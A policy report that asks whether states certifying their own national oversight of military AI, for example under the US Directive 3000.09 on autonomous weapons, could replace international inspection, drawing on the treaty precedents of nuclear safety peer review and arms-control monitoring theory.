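# Certified National Oversight of Military AI as a Substitute for International Inspection

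## What certified national oversight would mean

Certified national oversight is a way to include military AI in an international agreement without letting foreign officials inspect it. An international body sets standards for civilian AI and checks how each member state enforces them. Military and intelligence AI stays under each state's own rules. Instead of admitting inspectors, each state sends the body a certificate formally stating that its military AI is under specified national oversight. If nobody outside the state checks whether that statement is true, the arrangement is self-certification.

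The most important audience for a state's certificate of oversight is a rival state. Suppose one state certifies that senior officials approve every autonomous weapon system (a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention) before its forces may use it. A rival has to decide whether to believe this, and whether believing it is a reason to change what it builds or deploys. The certificate gives assurance if it justifiably raises the rival's confidence that the statement is true. In arms control, such confidence usually comes from verification, which is any process by which others test a state's statement. Inspection is a form of verification in which foreign or international officials check on site with a right of access.

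### Where the parts come from

The scheme combines ideas from separate sources. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave individual firms and AI projects to national regulators. To be certified, a state would have to write the agreed standards into its law and show that it can enforce them. The proposal draws partly on civil aviation, where a UN agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The US regulator can ban the airlines of a state that falls short. Under the AI proposal, members would penalise uncertified states by refusing goods whose supply chains include AI from those states, and might also withhold specialised chips.

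This plan does not cover military AI. Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian unless a state directs its development for sensitive uses, such as military or intelligence work, and they want civilian and non-civilian AI governed separately. They argue that companies do most frontier development and that arms control is slow and often fails, so civilian rules should not wait for it. They also consider military regulation urgent, want states to pursue it in parallel, and expect civilian governance to be a testing ground for methods that might later be applied to military AI.

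Extending their certificate to military AI would therefore be a new step, and it would remove much of what makes the civilian certificate effective. The state would certify itself, whereas in the civilian plan the international body issues the certificate after examining the state. Hans Blix, when he ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared his inspectors to the company that checks a building's lift, and doubted that a notice from the building's owner would be as credible. Trager and colleagues cite this remark in favour of outside monitoring. The trade penalty would also be weaker, because a defence ministry that trains a targeting model for its own use has no export market to lose. Members could in principle still make a state's civilian certificate depend on its military one.

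The boundary between civilian and military AI is also unclear. Trager and colleagues define military AI by who built it, but elsewhere by the context in which people use it. A commercial language model that an army buys and adapts is civilian under the first definition and military under the second. Unless the agreement settles such cases, a government could move a system out of international view by reclassifying it as military.

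The security exemption has a precedent in treaty law. In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), the European human-rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the convention without conditions. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, "with the understanding that" it conducts them consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions and processes. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and, where the relevant treaties so require, be necessary and proportionate. If a system has both security and ordinary uses, the convention still covers the ordinary ones.

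Critics have called Article 3(2) a blanket exemption, the term used in Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024). This overstates the text, which attaches conditions to the exemption, but it is close to right about how little other states would learn. Article 24 requires each party to report within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, but only on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private actors under Article 3(1). Neither article requires a party to disclose that it has used the security exemption or to show that it meets the conditions. Another party could raise a complaint at the Conference of the Parties or seek negotiations, but it would have to bring its own evidence.

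The convention exempts national-security activities on stated conditions, but it has no certificate to show that a state meets them. Trager and colleagues propose such a certificate but don't cover military AI. Together they outline the scheme, though neither supplies a military standard for states to certify against. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describe separate efforts on military and civilian AI during 2025. Many of the talks were still about terminology and key concerns, with little on concrete remedies.

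### The ladder of assurance

A certificate is one of several assurances that a state could offer a rival. These can be ranked roughly by how much secrecy the state gives up, and those that require giving up more also tend to provide others with more evidence.

1. A political statement. A government announces principles that it intends to follow, as the states behind the US-led Political Declaration on military AI have done. Others learn what the government professes in public. They can criticise it, but it owes them no reply.

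2. A declaration. The state reports facts about its own forces, programmes or stocks. Rivals can now compare a number or a list with their own intelligence. One that finds a discrepancy can object, though it may have to reveal how it knows.

3. A periodic report. The state answers the same questions at fixed intervals, ideally in a common format. Readers can follow changes over time, and a late or missing report is visible to everyone. The body's secretariat can ask where it is, even if it has no power to judge the contents.

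4. A signed certificate. A named office or official vouches for a definite proposition, such as that every system of a certain type has passed a review. Outsiders learn who is responsible for the claim. If it later proves false, legislators at home and governments abroad can hold the signatory to it. Under self-certification the international body has no basis for rejecting the certificate beyond a defect of form.

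5. Peer review. Other states read the report or certificate and put questions, which the state answers in writing or in a meeting. They learn what it is willing to commit to on the record and what it declines to discuss. A rival can object in front of the other members.

6. A visit. Foreign officials go to a site by arrangement and see what the host shows them. They can compare it with the paperwork and complain if the host keeps a door closed, but the host still controls much of what they see.

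7. An inspection. Officials have a right of access under agreed rules, and a refusal is itself a breach. The inspecting body can make a finding against the state. The IAEA, for example, can refer a violation of nuclear safeguards to the UN Security Council.

The order is not strict. A rival may well learn more from a detailed periodic report than from a one-page certificate, which mainly adds a signature. States can also combine steps, for instance by opening certificates to peer review. This is probably the most that a scheme without foreign access to military sites could include, so it is worth seeing how peer review works where states already use it.

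### Peer review under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, has the same limit in scope that the AI scheme would have. According to a booklet from the IAEA (2024), which hosts the convention's meetings, it applies to land-based civil nuclear power plants, so it does not cover naval reactors or weapons facilities.

Each party writes a national report on how it meets its obligations. The parties then divide into country groups, which review their members' reports in detail. Under the IAEA guidelines, any party may question any other party's report, either in writing beforehand or orally at the meeting. For the April 2026 meeting, the reports were due on 1 September 2025, the questions on 15 December and the answers on 16 March.

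The parties submitted 5,481 written questions and left only 79 unanswered, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). But of the 98 parties, 13 filed no report, 11 did not attend and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 runs a nuclear power plant, which makes their missing reports less of a safety concern. Eleven more parties, including China, filed late. In response, the meeting encouraged fuller participation and asked the secretariat to continue its capacity-building work.

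The review reports are mild. Each country group agrees on its reports by consensus, and the reviewed state presumably has a say in the wording because it belongs to the group. The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026) records that Sweden complied with three articles because it submitted its report, attended the meeting, gave a presentation and answered questions. The group also listed challenges, such as whether the Swedish regulator has enough staff time for both new and existing reactors. These challenges are useful to a regulator, but the compliance findings concern Sweden's participation in the review and give little indication of whether its plants are safe.

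Disputes between adversaries are even harder to settle. At the 2026 meeting, one party reported that it had lost control of a nuclear installation because of armed conflict and could only partly meet its obligations. Other parties disagreed with the reporting on the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety summary refers readers to their statements without resolving the disagreement. A party can also keep its own report off the IAEA's public website by objecting. When the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed the parties in 2010 for *Nuclear Safety*, there were already complaints about limited public access. Some parties also noted that the national reports contained no performance metrics for judging progress.

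A similar process for military AI would let a rival ask pointed questions and notice which ones went unanswered, but it would not show whether the answers were true. In the nuclear version, every party also wants to prevent accidents at the others' plants, and power stations are hard to hide. Military AI would largely lack both advantages.

### Three claims a state might certify

A government could sign the statement "Our military AI is under national oversight" and mean quite different things by it. It might mean that rules exist, that its forces follow them, or that it has no systems of a certain kind.

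The easiest claim to support is that rules exist, because the state can publish them. A US certificate could point to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and to the 2024 national security memorandum on AI. The certificate would add little where the rules are already public and most where they are secret, but outsiders cannot read secret rules to check the claim. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence from its survey partly because states often govern defence AI through unpublished instruments, and researchers using the public record cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that was never written.

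To show that its forces follow the rules, a state needs records of practice, such as how many systems went to review, how many failed, who granted waivers and what happened after an accident. Evaluators in other fields look for this kind of evidence. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body against money laundering, uses 11 defined outcomes to assess whether a state's authorities carry out its laws, and Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for civilian AI. For a military, the same records could reveal which weapons it is developing and where they fail, so a state may be honest about its compliance and still refuse to share them.

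The hardest claim to establish is that certain systems do not exist, because a single hidden system would make it false and no set of documents can rule one out. Hidden AI systems are harder to find than hidden missiles or reactors, since running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one, and software can be copied without a factory.

Even an honest declaration that a state has no autonomous weapons depends on definitions that states have not agreed on. Bruun and colleagues report that in the 2025 UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, India, Japan and Singapore were among the states that wanted the category to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. Most other states thought that selection already included identification, and worried that listing it separately would narrow the talks too far. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted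 to keep the word "lethal", which most states wanted to drop. Under a narrow enough definition, a government could truthfully certify that it has no autonomous weapons while fielding systems that a rival would consider autonomous weapons.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what a certificate would be worth. Some think certification is enough, because states will not open military AI to foreign inspectors and a formal commitment to working national oversight is the most an agreement can realistically require. Others think the certificate is empty, because a government with something to hide would sign the same words as any other government. A third view is that certificates do not prove compliance but are still useful, because they can reduce misperception and give rivals a definite statement to question.

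## The national rules that a certificate would describe

A certificate of national oversight can't be worth more to a rival than the rules it describes. The US rules are a good example because much of the text is public and detailed. An American certificate would draw on a Pentagon directive about autonomous weapons, a presidential memorandum on AI in national security, and laws that require reports to Congress. In June 2026 the White House replaced the memorandum and ordered a new directive, so some of these rules have lapsed and others may soon change.

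### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense issued the first edition of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), in 2012. The latest public edition, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it on 25 January 2023. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official news article, attributed the update to advances in technology and changes in the department's structure and the security environment, and described the core of the policy as unchanged.

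The directive covers armed systems from design to use, but only some of them need senior review, which is approval by top Pentagon officials. Whether a weapon needs it depends on who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. So a drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks a tank column that its operator picked out, but autonomous if it searches an area for any tank of a particular model.

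Semi-autonomous weapons can still do much on their own, such as finding and tracking potential targets, ranking selected targets and timing the shot. They do not need senior review as long as the department does not intend them to work autonomously in any mode.

Several kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt. Most are operator-supervised defensive systems that fire only at materiel (equipment, not people). They may protect bases and crewed vehicles or ships against attacks that come very fast or in great numbers, and they may protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The other exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel. All of these weapons still need a legal review and testing, and they go through the department's ordinary approval process.

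A weapon that has passed senior review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". The directive sets no threshold for a substantial change. For a weapon that depends on machine learning, officials would have to decide which software updates are routine and which create a system they haven't approved. A working group from offices across the department advises on whether a weapon needs review.

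The directive does not cover some military AI, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon system. Software that proposes targets to a human planner might not count as a weapon system, though it may shape an attack more than the missile does. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them. Under the 2023 text, a government could truthfully certify that every weapon requiring senior review had received it, but the certificate would cover little of the AI that a modern army uses.

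### What the officials must verify

A weapon that the department both develops and fields must pass senior review twice, once before development and once before fielding. The first review mostly concerns designs and plans, while the second requires demonstrated results.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
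| Human judgment | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist for testing under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance under those conditions and shown that staff can reprogram the system quickly |
| Failures | The design addresses and minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
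| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The timing of the reviews allows much work to go unreviewed. For a major programme, formal development begins at a set milestone in the acquisition process, after early research and technology work. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A certificate that the United States had reviewed every autonomous weapon before fielding could therefore be true while its forces tried out prototypes that no senior official had approved. A rival would probably want to know about those prototypes, since they indicate which weapons the United States may field next.

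Review also allows some risk. The Department of Defense defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The officials who decide what is acceptable, and the members of the working group that supports them, belong to the department that wants the weapon. The officials are more senior than the programme office and have some distance from it, but the process has no outside reviewer.

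All AI in these weapons must also comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive lists, and with its strategy for responsible AI. The six tenets of responsible AI that the Pentagon circulated in 2021 are less formal. They come from a memo and not a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who directed a GAO review of how projects apply them, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A certificate would have to specify which of these documents it covers.

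### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Its glossary defines terms as ordinary as "operator", but not this phrase. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve each target, because the directive permits weapons that select their own targets. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the United States called "appropriate" a flexible term. On this reading, the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and people can exercise judgment beforehand, when they decide how, when and where to use the weapon.

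The surrounding requirements make the phrase somewhat more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and how to switch functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to use the weapon lawfully and with appropriate care.

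Suppose an air force releases a drone to hunt missile launchers over one valley for half an hour, and nobody will see the target before the drone fires. The reviewing officials could still find the level of human judgment appropriate if the commander understood the limits of the search and tests had shown that the drone kept to them. They could also reject the same design as too risky for a valley with civilian traffic. A rival who read a certificate that all US weapons allow appropriate human judgment would learn that officials had reached this conclusion about each weapon, but not which decisions are left to people and which to the machine.

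### Waivers and secrecy

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive senior review. The directive doesn't define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver can lift the approvals and the checks that go with them. It doesn't cover the duties to test a weapon and review its legality, which are in other parts of the directive, so a weapon that receives a waiver should still have had some testing and a legal review.

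The department creates records that could support a certificate. Its acquisition guidance must require documentation of each decision that a weapon is exempt, preferably before development and again before fielding. In principle, then, officials could count the weapons they had approved, rejected, exempted and waived. But DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about particular weapons, said the department could not comment on the review process for any of them. The full procedure is public, but an outsider may not know whether a given weapon went through it.

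### The 2024 memorandum and its framework

Much military and intelligence AI analyses data or supports decisions without being a weapon. The Biden administration tried to cover it with National Security Memorandum 25, issued on 24 October 2024, and its companion, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework set different rules for different uses and prohibited some outright, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or ethnicity from biometric data alone, and removing the human from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

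Other uses counted as high-impact, broadly when an AI system's output would be the main basis for a decision that could seriously affect national security, rights or safety. Examples were classifying someone as a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action. At a minimum, agencies had to assess the risks and expected benefits of such a system, test it in realistic conditions, obtain an evaluation from someone who had not helped to build it, train its operators and keep monitoring it in use.

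Each agency's chief AI officer was responsible for this work and could waive a practice for a particular system, but had to explain in writing why following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Each year, agencies also had to send the president's national security adviser an inventory of their high-impact uses, including those under waiver.

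The inventory was the most useful part for a certificate. A named official in each agency could have used it to certify how many high-impact systems the agency ran and how many lacked a required safeguard. Foreign governments had no right to see the inventory, but an official who certified complete compliance would have known that the White House held figures that might contradict the claim.

### Reports to Congress

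The reporting duties for autonomous weapons come from statute. Section 1066 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report annually to the congressional defence committees, through 2029, on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to give notice of each waiver within 30 days, stating the reason, the system and the duration. Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act had already required it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive.

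The directive does not specify how long waivers last or who must be told of them, and these laws partly make up for that. They also give information to people who do not answer to the president. If the executive certified to an international body that it had granted no waivers after notifying Congress of two, members and staff of the defence committees would know that the certificate was false. They might not be free to reveal this, since a notice can contain classified information. Still, issuing a false certificate would be riskier for the executive than if it held the only records.

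However, the reports depend on the directive's categories. If a new edition exempted more weapons from senior review, fewer weapons would need a waiver, and Congress would receive fewer notices even if the armed forces fielded the same systems. A rival could then mistake the drop in waivers for better compliance.

### The change of June 2026

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), on 5 June 2026. It rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", removing the framework's list of prohibited uses, its minimum practices and its inventories. The Secretary of War, as the administration calls the Secretary of Defense, was to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum set the same deadline for a new policy on AI in national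 security systems and for a classified annex on sensitive issues.

The White House argues that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and left the military dangerously dependent on single suppliers. The memorandum also argues that competitors were deploying military AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. It presents the change as a way to adopt AI faster while keeping it under control. AI systems must be reliable, controllable and operated within the law, and agencies must test them. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable. The memorandum forbids the use of AI for censorship or unlawful surveillance. It also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can switch off or materially change a system that US forces depend on.

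Some of these duties resemble the old ones but are much more general. The framework listed forbidden uses and the steps required before a risky system went into service, while the public text of NSPM-11 mostly states aims and orders agencies to write the details. For instance, it does not mention keeping a human in nuclear decisions, although Congress had separately adopted a policy of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The memorandum's waivers let agencies keep contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, but do not apply to weapons approval.

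The new governance policy could restore some of the detail. It must include implementation and reporting requirements, and should match the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025, have their own category of high-impact AI, with minimum practices, inventories and waivers. But NSPM-11 doesn't require the government to publish the new policy, and foreign governments won't be able to read the classified annex. If the annex contains exceptions, a certificate based on the public text could be misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

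The updated directive was due on 3 September 2026, but no new text had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon might have issued one internally, in which case Congress should have received notice under the fiscal 2024 act. NSPM-11 orders an update to the 2023 edition but does not cancel it, so that edition presumably stays in force until a replacement takes effect.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story. The new doctrine foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public version dates from 2018. In response, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop"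 for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Directive 3000.09 requires less than this, so certifying compliance with the directive alone would not commit the United States to what the official said.

Pressure for speed also affects weapons that never reach senior review. A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Any official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, and commanders should weigh both the danger of delay and the danger of using the weapon. Many counter-drone systems are probably exempt from senior review because they defend against fast attacks by equipment, so the legal and safety reviews are their main checks.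 A lawyer may well be able to review a familiar system properly in 10 days, but a certificate would record only that the review was completed, and a rival could not tell from it how thorough the lawyer had been.

The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone work together. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that an internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operations and describes plans for the command to have "service-like authorities". The 2023 directive makes the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for senior review. Other combatant commanders must not use weapons outside the exemptions without approval, but have no explicit duty to submit them. If the new command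 begins to develop its own weapons, the directive should make it responsible for submitting them too.

### Attempts to put the rules into law

Congress may settle some of this by statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would write the existing senior review into law and spell out what appropriate human judgment involves. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, let people intervene or end an attack, include a fail-safe for manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls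 on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning, including some targeting software that the directive now leaves out.

A law of this kind would make a certificate more stable, because a president could not rescind the law by memorandum. It would also give the signatory more definite facts to certify, such as whether a weapon keeps records of how it selected its targets. However, the draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, and the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

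Experts who spoke to Small Wars Journal (2026) doubted that codifying the directive would be enough. One of them, Tsotniashvili, considered it a necessary step but feared that without accountability mechanisms it might preserve only the appearance of human control. The drafts are not yet law. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the act, with control of both chambers about to change hands.

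### Britain, France, India and Russia

Other military powers have fewer public rules, and the texts they publish are harder to compare. Britain comes closest to the American level of detail. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that applies across defence, a wider scope than that of Directive 3000.09. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval. Military lawyers at a ministry research centre review the legality of new weapons, and the ministry does not routinely publish their findings.

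France relies more on stated principles. In 2021, its Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, published an opinion that rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted "partially autonomous" ones under conditions. The committee used "fully autonomous" only for weapons that could act without any human supervision and change their own rules of operation. Its rejection therefore does not cover some weapons that Directive 3000.09 classifies as autonomous.

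In October 2024, India launched a framework that gives developers and evaluators criteria for judging whether military AI is trustworthy, based on principles such as reliability, security and transparency. A Defence AI Council under the defence minister provides overall direction, so responsibility stays within the ministry. Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for weapons with AI in 2022, which outsiders know mostly from summaries by Russian diplomats in UN papers. Russia maintains that existing international law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons.

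Britain, France and Russia also have a treaty obligation, under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. India and the United States are not parties to the protocol, though the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 lets each state design its own review and doesn't require it to publish the result. Britain, France and Russia could therefore sign the same certificate that they review new weapons, even if one employed a standing team of lawyers with access to test data and another asked a single official to read the manufacturer's description.

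## The case for national oversight with certification

The United States and Russia both reject international supervision of military AI and want each state to govern its own, but neither has offered to send certificates to an international body. Supporters of certification would add that step, and they argue that demanding inspection would do more harm than good.

### What governments have said

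Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology policy director, told a UN debate on AI in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025). At the India AI Impact Summit, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must serve the needs of particular people, "and so it must be local".

Those speeches were about AI in general, but the US delegation made the same objection about military AI in its *Explanation of vote* against a 2025 UN resolution on the subject. It did not want "America's warfighters" under a global regime, and argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". It also called the United States the "gold standard" for military use of AI, and noted that the US defence department was the first in the world to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons. On this view, the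 United States already has good rules, and foreign supervision would add nothing to them.

In a June 2026 position paper, the Russian Federation (2026) warned against "arbitrary international oversight" and wanted the regulation of military AI to "remain at the discretion of the States", with any exchange of information voluntary. Russia also objects to international standards for "responsible" military AI, because nobody has settled who decides which uses are responsible, or by what criteria. Certification has the same problem, since a body that collects certificates has to choose what they certify.

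India's position is milder. NDTV reported that its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines". He wanted human oversight throughout a system's life, which is compatible with either national or international checks.

In *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, Cheverton (2025) found that the most far-reaching civilian AI rules exempt military use and that defence institutions rely mainly on their own standards. She warns that civilian rules still affect armies despite the exemptions, because armies use technology that those rules shape. She recommends that military technical standards match civilian ones as far as possible. This would make a certificate more informative to outsiders, who would know what a system had to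 do to earn it.

### What inspectors would learn

The best theoretical argument against inspecting military AI is the trade-off between transparency and security described in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). Monitoring that is good enough to show compliance may also expose weaknesses that a rival can exploit. In the paper's model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it and can respond by attacking or by arming too. A deal would spare both states from arming and fighting, but the monitoring must make cheating too risky to be worthwhile without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If even the least monitoring that would deter cheating reveals too much, no deal is possible.

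The first requirement can be written as:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal saves, which is also the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is the cheater's gain from having the new arms instead of being caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

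Suppose S is 20, G is 100 and k is 2, and ignore the discount. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success per period, the monitor must detect at least a third of unfinished efforts. If that chance doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the monitor must detect seven in eight. These numbers are only illustrative, but software is a difficult case because a secret effort may succeed quickly, since a military can copy a finished model onto new machines or change its behaviour with an update.

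Coe and Vaynman's model may even understate the problem. They assume that a rival learns of successful arming immediately, because the newly armed state wants to use its power as leverage. But a state could keep a better AI targeting model hidden until a war. The monitor would then have to detect the effort to build it, because the rival would not otherwise find out before the war and end the deal.

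International inspectors would need access to very sensitive material. To check what a targeting model does, they might ask for its test results, its training data or the model itself. An inspector who learned which images the model misreads would also know how to hide a tank from it. Inspectors would have to return after each update because their earlier findings would be out of date. Even disclosure on paper carries some risk. Cheverton notes that a registry of the commercial models underlying defence tools could endanger security if hostile actors gained access to it.

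*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Monitoring has to be more intrusive when the uses look alike, and each inspection exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widespread. Arms control failed for almost every technology with both properties, including drones and cyber weapons. Much military AI appears to have both as well, since an army might use the same model to plan deliveries and strikes.

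Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, largely to protect Saddam Hussein. The office that hid the programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior US officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons. A state that refuses AI inspectors might likewise have nothing illegal to hide.

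But the theory doesn't show that a certificate would work. Where a rival's own intelligence is inadequate and inspection would reveal too much, Coe and Vaynman predict that states will make no deal. They count voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, so a detailed certificate might help a little. But it would not lower the level of detection that an arms limit needs.

The trade-off can also change. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of Soviet intermediate-range missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators agreed on narrower access later in the decade, after the United States had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. The resulting treaty eliminated that class of land-based missiles. A neutral monitor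 that reported only whether a state was complying could also help, if both sides trusted it. That trust would be hard to win, since the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

Supporters of certification can reply that sensors can measure a missile's size and shape, while the purpose of software is much harder to determine from outside. They can also propose that a certificate promise only that officials test and review weapons, in which case a state gains little by lying and a rival needs less proof. The second reply is good, but supporters who make it give up the claim that certificates could support limits on which systems a state builds.

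### Whether anyone would join

Every important state might refuse to join an AI agency that demanded access to military sites. Trager and colleagues' civilian plan relies on members to withhold trade from uncertified states, and that would achieve little if the main producers of AI and chips were not members. Exempting military AI removes a likely reason for those producers to stay out, and an agency with weak military provisions could still do useful civilian work.

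Recent talks on autonomous weapons support this argument. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the talks take place, agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they left open whether it should be legally binding. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. The parties agreed to much less than those states wanted, and even a binding instrument might not involve inspection.

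However, the same governments turn down much weaker arrangements. The 2025 resolution that the United States opposed set up three days of informal talks in Geneva, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The United States did not attend the talks in June 2026, as Klare (2026) reported. In February 2026, a summit on military AI in Spain produced a text close to the certificate idea. Its signatories would share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security". Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Dropping inspection may therefore be necessary to bring in the largest military powers, but it clearly isn't enough.

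Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals have to be open to a deal in principle before the details of monitoring matter. A government that expects to win an AI race may see no reason to sign even a lenient agreement.

The best reply is that Washington objects mainly to the UN and to central control. The US delegation welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to closer cooperation on some technology and cyber issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The United States might therefore exchange certificates with a few other governments. This would keep some of the scheme's value, but without the international body that was supposed to receive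 the certificates.

### Military exclusions in aviation and shipping law

States have joined treaties with military exclusions before, and some of those treaties pair the exclusion with a duty of care. The 1944 Chicago Convention, the basis of international civil aviation law, does not apply to state aircraft, which include military, customs and police aircraft. But Article 3(d) requires states to have "due regard for the safety of navigation of civil aircraft" when they write rules for their state aircraft.

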